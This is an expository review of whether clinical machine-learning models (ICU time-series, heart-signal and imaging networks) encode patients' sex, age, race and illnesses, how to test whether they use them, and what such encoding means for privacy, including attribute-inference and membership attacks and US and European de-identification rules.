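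The language-model summaries come in between. They average about 230 tokens (word fragments), compared with 6,100 for the full record written out as text, and they rarely mention sex. They still gave AUCs of around 0.6.

With an AUC that low, a classifier can put nearly all patients in one class even when it works properly. About 64% of PPICU patients are men, and the evidence for a given patient will rarely be strong enough to outweigh those odds. A well-calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.60 that predicts the more likely sex for each patient would label only about 5% of patients as women and be right about 64.4% of the time. The summaries scored between 64.3% and 65.2%. Class imbalance therefore explains why these classifiers seem to collapse even though their AUCs are above 0.5.

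### Sixty variables instead of 108

Ji and colleagues used 60 variables for MIMIC-IV, compared with Liao and Voldman's 108. The smaller set may lack some clues to sex, but it can't lack many. The TSDE representation is computed from the same 60 variables, so they must contain enough information for an AUC of at least 0.812. That is 0.045 below Liao and Voldman's control, and the choice of patients and classifiers could account for some of the gap. The 60 variables include haemoglobin, creatinine and the ventilator's tidal volume, which are some of the more promising clues to sex.

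In ICU data from MIMIC-IV, classifiers also predicted sex better from TSDE's hidden representation than from the raw series. The best AUC was 0.812 with TSDE and 0.761 with a filled-in grid of the raw series, so TSDE evidently made the information easier for these classifiers to use. In HiRID the grid did better, with an AUC of 0.810 compared with 0.688 for TSDE.

### Age errors that are hard to believe

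The age results from Ji and colleagues are more puzzling. Nearly every method has an average error between 0.76 and 0.82, which would be astonishingly low if the unit were years.

The figures must be in standard deviations instead. The mean squared error is close to 1.00 throughout, the same as guessing the average age for everybody. If ages follow a bell curve, that guess also gives an average absolute error of 0.80. So none of the methods learned much about age, including those that predicted sex quite well.

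The measurements very likely contain some information about age, because Liao and Voldman's control reached 0.876 for age on data from the same hospital. The classifiers more plausibly failed because of a fault in the training or in the age labels. This conclusion is less certain than the one about sex, because no classifier in the study predicted age successfully, which would have shown that the task was possible. Even so, the results cannot support the group's claim that Record2Vec makes age no easier to infer than other methods do, because the classifiers failed with every method.

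Record2Vec's transfer tests reveal little about whether the models encode sex. A sex classifier trained on TSDE representations of MIMIC-IV patients was right for only 46% of PPICU patients, fewer than if it had labelled everyone male. But the hospitals record different sets of variables, and the mortality classifiers also failed to transfer, with AUCs of about 0.5 for TSDE and all three kinds of hourly grid, so the failure wasn't specific to sex. Liao and Voldman's probes performed much better on a new database.

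### Ten seconds of heart signals

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, trained a network on bedside monitor signals instead of hourly tables, which leave out most of what a monitor records. The training data were 3.41 million pairs of ten-second recordings from the MIMIC-III waveform database and VitalDB, another collection of patient monitoring data. Each pair consists of one ECG lead and a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which tracks blood volume by shining light through the skin, as a smartwatch does.

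The network learned without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of the signals and by giving similar representations to recordings from the same person. The researchers then froze it and trained XGBoost to predict patient attributes in MIMIC-III from its representations.

The AUC was 0.900 for sex and 0.877 for hypertension, which was defined by diagnosis codes. For age, the predictions explained 61% of the variation between patients (R² = 0.61). If ages in the test group were as spread out as in Liao and Voldman's cohort, the typical error would be about ten years.

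The same test on other frozen models gave AUCs for sex from 0.656 to 0.880. The two lowest came from the general-purpose time-series models MOMENT (0.656) and Chronos (0.770). Chronos's result shows that a model can preserve a fair amount of information about sex without specialising in heart signals.

These numbers may be somewhat too high. The sex test used 51,400 recordings from MIMIC-III, and many patients contributed more than one. Liu and colleagues kept each patient's recordings together when they split the data for pretraining, but they do not describe how they split it for XGBoost. If the same patient's recordings were in both the training and test sets, XGBoost could have matched them to each other instead of detecting sex. This would be unusually easy here because the network learned to give each patient's recordings similar representations.

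The group describes the representations as privacy-preserving because a hospital could share them without sharing the raw signal. But the same experiments show that a recipient could use them to infer a patient's sex and whether the patient has hypertension, and to estimate the patient's age.

### Pretraining that rewards constant features

Most of the ICU networks discussed so far were trained to predict a clinical outcome. Many newer ones are first trained on unlabelled records, which may change what they encode.

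In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (30 November 2026), Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues trained an ICU network called GLIMPSE on three datasets, including 92,001 stays from MIMIC-IV. They left out age, sex and ethnicity because they were concerned that models relying on these would spread existing biases in care. They also left out treatments, since these reflect decisions that staff have already made. They kept body weight, which is a clue to sex.

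Linear classifiers on the frozen network were then used to predict death, length of stay and, for MIMIC-IV, 50 categories of diagnosis, including chronic comorbidities. Being able to read a chronic illness from the hidden representation counts as a sign of quality in this test, whereas Thakur and colleagues treated it as a leak.

GLIMPSE is trained to reconstruct measurements hidden from it and to predict the network's representation of a whole stay from a window of 12, 24 or 48 hours. Heart rate and blood pressure may change completely between a short window and the rest of the stay, but the patient's sex, age and chronic illnesses do not. The second task should therefore favour constant features such as these. The same reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' network, which learned to match recordings of one person made at different times.

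If this reasoning is right, such networks may encode static attributes more strongly than networks trained only to predict death. Krähenmann and colleagues have already trained versions of GLIMPSE with each goal alone, so probing both versions for sex and age would test this directly.

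## Whether the task needs the attributes and whether the model uses them

A probe that predicts sex from a mortality network's hidden layer with an AUC of 0.85 shows that the layer contains information about sex, but not that the task needs this information or that the network uses it. The task needs the information if even the best forecast would be less accurate without it, and the network uses it if changing the encoded sex would change the predicted risk. A network can use an attribute that the task doesn't need. For example, it can use age as a rough substitute for measurements it hasn't learned to use.

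### Adding the attributes to the forecast

Liao and Voldman ran one experiment on whether the task needs the attributes, in which they gave all 18 directly to the TCN that forecasts SOFA scores for sepsis patients. The attributes could enter at six points, from the input (point I) to a late stage of the network (point VI). At every point except the input, a small three-layer branch first turned them into 256 features, which the TCN received alongside its own features at every hour.

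Adding the attributes did not improve the forecasts. The error was 1.69 points without them, 1.69 when they entered at point I, V or VI alone, and 1.70 when they entered at several points or all six.

In a second test, the attributes entered the model at all six points, and a penalty discouraged large weights in the branches that processed them. One version of the penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights and the other with their squares. Under either version, a weight should stay large only if it reduces the forecast error enough to offset the penalty. The weights in these branches shrank by 2 to 7 orders of magnitude.

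Liao and Voldman conclude from both tests that the static information is "already encoded" in the time series and the hidden layers. But adding a column of random numbers would also have left the error at 1.69. The first test checks whether the attributes add information about the future SOFA score beyond what the measurements provide. Formally, it checks whether the conditional mutual information I(*S*; *A* | *X*) is above zero, where *S* is the score, *A* the attributes and *X* the table of measurements. This quantity is zero if the attributes can be determined from the measurements, but also if the attributes have no bearing on the score once the measurements are known.

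For most of the attributes, the study's probe results support the second explanation. The probes on this TCN reached AUCs of 0.823 for sex, 0.780 for race and 0.770 for diabetes. A classifier with an AUC of 0.823 would get the sex of about one patient in four wrong, so the true labels probably gave the network new information about many patients. The error still did not fall, so the information about sex missing from the hidden layers was apparently of little use for this forecast.

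That is not surprising, because the SOFA formula does not include sex, age or race, and the network receives many of the measurements that the formula uses. The "already encoded" explanation is more convincing for renal disease. Chronic kidney disease can keep the kidney part of the score high throughout a stay, but the network already gets that information from the creatinine values.

The first test could also have missed a small benefit. Suppose women's future scores were consistently 0.26 points higher than those of men with the same measurements. Adding sex as an input would then lower the network's error only from 1.690 to 1.685, a change that rounding to two decimal places can hide.

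The penalty test is even weaker. Liao and Voldman penalised only the branches for the static attributes, so the weights in the rest of the network were not under comparable pressure to shrink. More seriously, the attributes also entered at point I, which had no branch and so no penalty. The network could have kept using them there while the weights in the branches elsewhere fell to almost nothing. The unpenalised layers could also have amplified the branches' outputs, at least where the weights had shrunk a hundredfold rather than ten-millionfold.

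A control that moved creatinine from the main table to a penalised branch would make the result easier to interpret. If the creatinine weights remained nonzero while the weights for sex shrank to zero, the penalty would be separating useful from useless information.

Repeating the experiment on mortality would also help, since the study reports it only for SOFA scores in sepsis patients. A 40-year-old and an 85-year-old with identical measurements probably have different chances of survival, so age could well improve a mortality forecast.

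A little evidence comes from a model that does receive demographics. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) removed the time series from individual MIMIC-IV stays and examined the attention weights, which the model uses to combine its inputs. In one version of the model, attention shifted towards the demographic variables and the prediction was still correct. A version with different pretraining showed no such shift. This evidence comes from a handful of stays, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to what determines an output. At most, it suggests that demographics can substitute for missing measurements, not that they add information when the measurements are present.

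### What the outcome itself reveals

If older patients die more often, knowing that a patient died helps in guessing the patient's age. A mortality network that predicted death perfectly would therefore reveal something about age even if it encoded nothing but the outcome. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this imputation and contrast it with conditional leakage, which is what a representation reveals about an attribute among people with the same outcome.

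They also calculate how far imputation can go. Let β be the difference in outcome rate between the two groups, such as the death rate of older patients minus that of younger ones. The highest AUC for the attribute that anyone can reach from the outcome alone is

ceiling = 0.5 + |β|/2

In an invented example, 12% of patients above the age split die, compared with 6% of those below it. Suppose we pick one older and one younger patient at random and guess that the one who died is older. Only the older patient dies in 0.12 × 0.94, or 11.3%, of such pairs, and the guess is then correct. In 83.4% of pairs both die or both survive, so we have to guess at random and are right half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.113 + 0.834/2, or 0.53, which matches the formula with β = 0.06.

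He et al. prove that the ceiling also applies to hidden representations that contain no information about the attribute beyond what the outcome provides. In such a representation, older and younger survivors have the same distribution of scores, and so do older and younger patients who died. A probe can then do better than chance only by distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, which is again imputation. An AUC above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but such leakage is still possible when the AUC is below it.

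The probes on Liao and Voldman's mortality networks reached about 0.86 for age. Their paper doesn't report death rates by age group, but the ceiling must be far below that. In the general cohort, 9.2% of stays ended in death, and the age split divides patients roughly in half. Even if every death had been in the older half, the death rates would be 18.4% and zero, and the ceiling would be 0.59. A ceiling of 0.86 would require at least 36% of the patients to have died.

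The same reasoning gives a minimum for conditional leakage. If 12% of older patients and 6% of younger patients die, about 83% of the pairs of older and younger patients have the same outcome. Even if the probe ranked all the other pairs correctly, it would need an AUC of about 0.83 among patients with the same outcome to reach 0.86 overall. Most of the age information the probe recovers is therefore not a by-product of information about who died.

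This argument is harder to apply to severe liver disease. A rare and often fatal illness can have a large β without raising the overall death rate much, so we would need the actual death rates of patients with and without the disease.

### Risk is finer than the outcome

A mortality network can exceed the ceiling without encoding age as such, because it estimates the risk of death, and that risk can reveal more about age than the yes-or-no outcome does.

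Suppose that every patient's true risk of dying is either 2% or 22%, and that half of the older patients but only a fifth of the younger ones are at high risk. The death rates are again 12% and 6%, so the ceiling is still 0.53. But a probe could predict age with an AUC of 0.65 from a network that encoded only each patient's true risk, because a high-risk patient who survives is still more likely to be in the older group. This counts as conditional leakage under He and colleagues' definition, although the network has learned only what it was trained to predict.

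The probe on the predicted risk alone, which Liao and Voldman did not report, would show how far this accounts for the 0.86.

He and colleagues found a case in which a model's output alone exceeds the ceiling. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which treats it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, which gives a ceiling of 0.886. A linear classifier's pneumothorax score distinguished images with a tube from those without one with an AUC of 0.909.

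They consider this consistent with the classifier using the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. But a larger collapse could both raise the classifier's score and make doctors more likely to insert a tube, so the comparison alone isn't enough to tell whether the classifier responds to the tube. Among images with the same diagnosis, a probe on the full representation still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.870.

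In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) also held the diagnosis constant, by comparing only chest X-rays from patients who shared a diagnosis, such as fluid around the lungs. They applied 13 methods for detecting sex or race in the representations. In one dataset, an average of 6.6 of the 13 methods detected sex and 6.3 detected race. In the other, from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV, an average of 7.0 detected sex, but there were too few non-White patients to test race reliably.

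These counts overstate the evidence, because three of the methods gave positive results even on synthetic data with nothing to find. Without those three, the averages fall to between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 10, which the paper describes as moderate. The diagnosis therefore probably does not account for all the demographic information in the images. Cajas and colleagues caution that detecting an attribute does not necessarily mean the model relies on it.

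### Removing an attribute and watching the output

To test whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change the hidden layer and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a way to do this in *Amnesic Probing* for BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They wanted to know whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can easily read from it.

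They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden representation. They then deleted the directions the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They fed the altered representation to BERT's original word-prediction layer. If BERT had been using the property in that representation, its predictions should get worse.

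Deleting any direction can hurt performance, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model back the true value of the property and retrained the next layer. If performance recovered, the deletion had probably removed little else of importance.

The table gives the results for four of the six properties, all as percentages of correct answers. BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any deletion. (This was a version of the task in which it could see the word it had to predict.)

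| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deleting the property | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced it by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. The probes were least accurate on grammatical role, and deleting that information caused the largest drop. That drop is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 directions, nearly the whole representation, and deleting as many at random was almost as damaging.

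Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much damage deletion caused. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result is enough to show that a model can encode a property clearly without using it at that point.

Deleting an attribute from a layer tests only whether the model still uses it at that point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer use them by the last one. An ICU network could likewise use age in an early layer to estimate a patient's risk. Deleting age from the last layer might then change the prediction little, even though age had already shaped it.

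### Encoding and reliance in medical images

Two 2026 studies used related methods on medical images, and both found that the best-encoded attributes were often not the ones that mattered most.

The broader of the two studies, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used 230,697 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. It tested 24 patient attributes, including 20 comorbidities taken from MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes. The researchers computed representations of the X-rays with six pretrained networks and trained linear classifiers on them to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. They then subtracted the part of the representation that an attribute could linearly predict, retrained the classifiers and measured how far their AUC fell.

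Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018, which is still small.

The performance loss depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding. The strength of this association, measured by the odds ratio, explained 50.6% of the variation in the loss. Among the yes-or-no attributes, how well a probe could read the attribute had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the loss, but it explained only another 0.6 percentage points of the variation once the association was accounted for.

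If ICU networks follow the same pattern, a mortality network should depend more on age than on sex, because age is usually the better predictor of death. It should depend very little on the chronic illnesses that had almost no association with death, even though Thakur and colleagues could read those illnesses from mortality networks. Nobody has tested either prediction.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* reports a similar mismatch for age and sex in six image networks. On one set of eye photographs, a linear probe explained about 65% of the variation in age when applied to RETFound and 34% when applied to DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Yet removing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma more with DINOv2 (0.090) than with RETFound (0.057). On another set, DINOv2's AUC fell by 0.008, the smallest drop among the three networks tested.

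A loss of accuracy can have two causes. The classifier may be using age as a shortcut, because the glaucoma patients in the dataset happen to be older. Or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, in which case removing age also removes real signs of the disease.

To test whether performance fell because the model used age and sex as a shortcut or because they share signs with the disease, the study paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeated the removal on these pairs alone. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in such pairs, so a drop caused by the shortcut should disappear, while one caused by shared signs should remain. The study also removed directions based on shuffled ages and sexes to measure how much removing any direction lowers performance.

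All 12 combinations of network and disease dataset lost accuracy before matching. After matching, none had an excess loss larger than 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect, so the study attributes the original losses to shortcuts. The smaller set of eye photographs had only 79 pairs, matched by age alone.

The evidence against shared signs is weaker than the evidence for shortcuts. When the researchers artificially made diseased eyes look older to the network, removing age and sex lowered the classifier's score by 0.125 before matching, but the matched test showed an excess of only 0.007, because the classifier had largely rebuilt the lost signal from other features. The matched test could therefore miss a moderate amount of real overlap.

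The study also found that training can change how much a network uses an attribute without changing its accuracy. On the smaller set of eye photographs, further training of RETFound left its AUC for glaucoma at about 0.83, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy people rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. ICU networks, whose layers are all trained on the clinical task, therefore may not behave like frozen image networks.

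Besides using a different type of data, both imaging studies retrained the classifier after removing the attribute, whereas Elazar and colleagues kept the original prediction layer. Retraining shows whether a classifier can do without the attribute, which is closer to testing whether the task needs it. A classifier that had relied on sex could switch to other features during retraining and perform just as well, so only an unchanged output layer can show whether the existing model was using the attribute.

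### An intervention for ICU networks

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) carried out this kind of intervention on FlatASCEND, a network trained on MIMIC-IV that generates plausible continuations of a patient's record. They studied how the network represents a drug's effect rather than demographics. The drug was warfarin, which slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory value called the INR.

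The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of FlatASCEND's hidden representations as a combination of 16 features chosen from a set of 3,072. Some of these features responded to high INR values. The researchers switched those off, let FlatASCEND continue the records of 200 patients, and measured whether warfarin still raised the INR as much. For comparison, they also switched off equally large random sets of features.

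Their method of switching features off would be useful elsewhere. An autoencoder reproduces a representation imperfectly, and the errors can hide the effect of a small change. So they computed the autoencoder's output with and without the chosen features and added only the difference to the original representation. This cut the noise by a factor of about 86.

The results were still inconclusive. The INR features had a larger effect than the average random set in three of the four experiments, but their effect never fell outside the range of the random sets. Even a result outside that range would have been weak evidence, because with only 10 to 20 random sets per experiment, a set of features with no special role would have a 5% to 9% chance of falling beyond all of them on a given side. The features were also unstable, with only 21% reappearing when Sainsbury and colleagues retrained the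 autoencoder from different random starting points.

FlatASCEND receives sex and age as inputs, so its results can't answer the question for networks that don't. In a network that receives sex, a researcher can switch the label and rerun the model, but Liao and Voldman's table has no sex label. Changing haemoglobin to a value more typical of the other sex would also change how anaemic the patient appears, so the researcher has to intervene in the hidden layers.

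1. Take the trained network and find the direction in one hidden layer that best separates women from men among the training patients.
2. For held-out patients, shift the representation along that direction, from the average for one sex to the average for the other, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the altered representation through the rest of the network with its original weights.
4. Record the change in each patient's predicted risk as well as the change in AUC. If every woman's risk rose slightly, the AUC might hardly move.
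5. Compare the changes with those from shifts of the same size along several hundred random directions, and along directions fitted to shuffled sex labels.
6. Repeat all this at earlier layers, in case the network uses sex before the last one.

The hardest part is finding a direction that represents sex rather than the measurements that reveal it. If the direction mostly tracks haemoglobin, shifting it will change the predicted risk because anaemia matters for survival. Researchers could reduce this problem by fitting the direction on men and women with similar haemoglobin, creatinine, diagnoses and outcomes, much as the eye study matched patients by age. Matching would remove some of the signal for sex, and the amount lost would be worth reporting.

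The test also needs a case with a known answer. One could resample the training data so that women die far more often than men, train a second network on it, and check that the intervention detects the dependence. If it did, and if at every layer of the original network the shift changed predicted risks no more than shifts in random directions did, then the mortality transformer would encode sex (AUC 0.851) without using it, at least in any form that a single direction can capture.

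## Consequences for privacy and fairness

If a hidden layer encodes sex, anyone who obtains the layer's output may be able to infer a patient's sex, even if the network does not use sex in its predictions. This problem, called attribute leakage, is easily confused with three others that need different remedies.

Label leakage occurs when training inputs contain a trace of the answer that would be missing in real use. If a network received discharge diagnosis codes while learning to predict death from the first 48 hours, it would look more accurate to its developer than it was, but this wouldn't expose the patient. Membership inference is a privacy concern, and means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Re-identification means attaching a name to a record. Attribute leakage can happen without either, since the ICU probes predicted the sex of unnamed patients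 whose records weren't used in training.

Differential privacy trains a model so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record, which protects against membership inference. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, explain its limits with a study that links smoking to heart disease. Differential privacy can hide whether a given smoker took part, but it doesn't hide the link, which would be there without that person. The relationship between haemoglobin and sex also doesn't depend on any one patient, so a network trained with differential privacy could still encode sex.

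### The overlearning attack

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe how an attacker could exploit a hidden representation. They say a model "overlearns" when it is trained on one task but also learns to recognise attributes that the task doesn't involve. In their scenario, the owner of the data runs the first part of a network locally and sends only the hidden representation to a remote server, which finishes the computation. The attacker sees the representation but not the original record.

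The attacker also needs records of other people, labelled with the attribute, and a way to run the first part of the network on them. The labelled records need not come from the same dataset, and the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the labelled records through the first part of the network and save the representations.
2. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from these representations.
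3. Apply the classifier to the representation of the target.

This is ordinary probing, except that in the last step the attacker doesn't know the answer.

One of their experiments used medical records of more than 55,000 patients from the Heritage Health Prize, a public competition. They reduced each record to 112 yes-or-no features, removed age, and trained a small network to predict whether the patient's Charlson index was above zero. The network was right for 84.3% of patients, compared with 66.3% for always giving the more common answer. The attack then placed patients in one of nine age groups with 32.5% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for always choosing the largest group.

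Older people have more chronic illnesses, so the index is associated with age, but too weakly to explain this result. Song and Shmatikov report an association of 0.149 between the two on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). That figure implies that someone who knew only whether the index was above zero could guess the age group with an accuracy of at most 0.16 + 0.149 × √0.16, or about 22%. The representation therefore revealed more about age than the outcome did. Still, the attacker guessed wrong for two patients in three, and without a control trained on the 112 features, it is unclear how much of the record's information about age the network had kept.

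Leaving a group out of the training data may not stop an attack from identifying its members. When networks were trained to recognise gender using faces of a single race, the attack could still tell four races apart with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on all four.

### Embeddings shared between hospitals

A hospital could contribute to a research project without releasing its hourly ICU tables by running them through a published network and sharing the hidden representations, often called embeddings. A recipient with the same network can then carry out the attack, using its own patients as the labelled records or, if it has none, patients from MIMIC-IV or eICU, which include sex, age and diagnoses.

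Liao and Voldman tested something close to this attack by applying the Boston probes to eICU patients. The general-cohort networks averaged an AUC of 0.72 for sex. At that AUC, an attacker would get the sex of about two in three patients right, if the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width. An attacker with labelled patients from the hospital that shared the embeddings could probably do better, as the probes did on Boston patients.

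Someone who already holds the raw series gains nothing from the embeddings. They can compute the embeddings themselves if they have the network, and in Boston the raw-series control did at least as well as every probe. For these attributes, sharing embeddings is therefore no worse than sharing the raw series. But a hospital might treat embeddings as a safe substitute and share them with people it wouldn't trust with the raw series. If the project needs only each patient's predicted risk, sharing that single number would reveal much less.

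### What Safe Harbor removes

Hospitals can share de-identified data without the restrictions of US health privacy law. Data count as de-identified if either a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small or the data meet the requirements of a checklist called Safe Harbor.

The current text of *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR lists 18 kinds of identifier that a hospital must remove. They include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also remove places smaller than a state, but it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages over 89 go into a single group. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could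 identify someone.

Safe Harbor is meant to prevent people from telling whose record it is, and it doesn't limit what else the record reveals. Its list of identifiers to remove doesn't include sex, race, diabetes or ages up to 89. A hospital can publish these and still comply, so inferring them from an embedding doesn't breach the rule.

Very old age is a partial exception. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, requires hospitals to group ages over 89, even if the data only imply them. An embedding that revealed a patient was 97 might be a problem, but the ICU probes only classified patients as above or below 67. The guidance grew out of a 2010 workshop, when hospitals were not sharing embeddings, and it is unclear whether an embedding could itself count as a "unique identifying" code, another item on the list.

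European regulators are stricter about inference. According to Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines judge anonymity by whether anyone can isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer information about the person. An embedding that reveals diabetes could therefore satisfy Safe Harbor but might not count as anonymous in Europe.

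### How far inferred attributes narrow the search

HHS estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, compared with more than half for full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Nearly all the difference comes from the full birth date and the longer ZIP code, which the ICU probes aren't designed to recover.

Suppose an attacker is trying to identify a patient among 10,000 candidates who resemble the Boston cohort, and infers that the patient is a woman in the older half. Keeping only the candidates who match leaves about 2,200. With the best AUCs in Boston, each guess would be right for a little under 80% of patients. If the errors are independent, both guesses would be right for about 60% of patients, and the attacker would discard the right person in the other 40% of cases.

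Inferred illnesses are of limited use for singling out a patient. A probe's prediction for a rare illness is usually negative, which rules out hardly anyone. A positive prediction would rule out nearly all other patients, but it is often wrong. If 5% of patients have severe liver disease and a probe with an AUC of 0.93 finds 80% of them, only about 28% of the patients it flags will have the disease, again assuming that the probe's scores follow bell curves. The true values of all 18 attributes might single out some patients, because 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 possible combinations and the Boston cohort has only 38,766 stays, but the inferred values contain too many errors to do this reliably.

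HHS points out that to name a patient from a unique combination of facts, an attacker also needs a source that lists names alongside some of the same facts, and a way to match the two. Laboratory values can be highly distinctive, but few people have access to a second copy of them.

Real cases of re-identification have relied on exact facts. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe how researchers compared 81 news stories about people in hospital with a Washington State health dataset that contained no names. The researchers matched 35 of the patients exactly, using details such as ZIP codes, diagnoses and admission dates. Knowing a patient's sex, inferred from a model's hidden layers, would add little to those details.

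Attribute inference is more worrying when the attacker already knows whose record it is. An employer or insurer who could link an embedding to a person might learn about kidney disease or diabetes that the person never disclosed.

### Membership inference

Models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on. A membership attack uses this difference to infer whether a person's record was in the training set. The attacker submits the record to the model and compares the prediction's confidence with the levels expected if the record had been in the training set and if it had not.

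The harm of revealing that someone was in a training set depends on which patients the set includes. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where membership reveals that a person has cancer. Membership in the training set of one of Liao and Voldman's sepsis networks would likewise reveal that a person had been in intensive care in Boston with organ failure and a suspected infection.

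Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets to measure each patient's privacy risk separately. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. In one dataset, from the emergency department of the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV, some patients remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker had only basic information such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Records of Black patients were 31% more common among the most vulnerable records than in the whole dataset, and records of patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common.

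These results weaken a reassuring finding about the privacy of ICU data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained four kinds of generator on MIMIC-IV to produce artificial ICU time series, then tried to infer from the output whose records had been used for training. No attack did better than chance once a generator had trained on more than 500 stays. But the researchers averaged attack success across all records, which can hide a few highly exposed patients. Their attackers also saw only the artificial data and couldn't query the model.

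*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) offers tests meant to distinguish harmful memorisation of patients from ordinary generalisation in health-record models. A probe that infers diabetes in a new patient depends on generalisation, so a model could leak patients' attributes even if it had memorised none of its training patients.

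### Encoding and membership risk in chest X-ray models

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, published in November 2026, Sahar Askari and Amin Golnari tested whether a model that strongly encodes a patient's demographics also exposes that patient to membership attacks. They used frozen networks to turn chest X-rays into embeddings, then trained 200 small classifiers to detect disease from the embeddings, each using a random half of the patients. For each patient, they measured how confidently a linear probe identified the correct sex, race or age group, and how easily an attack could tell which classifiers had trained on that patient.

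How strongly a network encoded an attribute was unrelated to the risk. Askari and Golnari ran 72 comparisons on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, using different attributes, networks, classifiers and random starting points. Every correlation was within 0.035 of zero, and each passed a statistical test designed to show that an effect is negligible, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. A second dataset had six exceptions, all for age, in which stronger encoding went with slightly lower risk.

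They also used linear erasure to remove sex, race and age from the CheXpert embeddings. Membership risk hardly changed, with an attack AUC of 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after in the most exposed case. The risk depended more on the classifier. On the same embeddings, a linear classifier detected disease as well as a larger nonlinear one, but had an attack AUC of 0.694 instead of 0.907. Training the larger classifier for a sixth as long also lowered its attack AUC to 0.694.

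Erasure did affect fairness. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with disease whom a model labels healthy. With BiomedCLIP, one of the networks, this rate was 0.167 higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and erasure cut the gap to 0.054. With another network, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.101. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over had been slightly less likely than the largest group to be underdiagnosed (a gap of −0.027), but after erasure they were slightly more likely (+0.035).

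Incomplete erasure limits what the privacy result can show. A nonlinear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly in one network, so the experiment can't show how removing the information completely would affect membership risk. The 72 comparisons are better evidence because they don't depend on erasure, but they cover small classifiers on frozen X-ray embeddings, which may behave differently from ICU networks trained from start to finish on patient data.

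### Linkage and sex in brain scans

Bajar and colleagues compared attribute inference with linkage, recognising that two records come from the same person. They computed embeddings of brain scans with five pretrained networks. For each scan, they picked the most similar other scan in the dataset and checked whether it came from the same person. They also trained a classifier to predict sex, using different people for training and testing. The table shows the results for a dataset of 150 people.

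| Network | Scans linked to the right person | Accuracy for sex (guessing is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92% | 68% |
| DINO-ViT | 82% | 79% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66% | 70% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 91% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 86% |

The networks' ranking by linkage risk is almost the reverse of their ranking by how much they reveal about sex. A hospital that chose SAM-Med3D because its embeddings were hard to link would have picked the second-worst network for hiding sex. Five networks are too few to show that the two risks generally trade off, but they do show that a network can do well on one and badly on the other. Linkage would be harder among thousands of patients than among 150.

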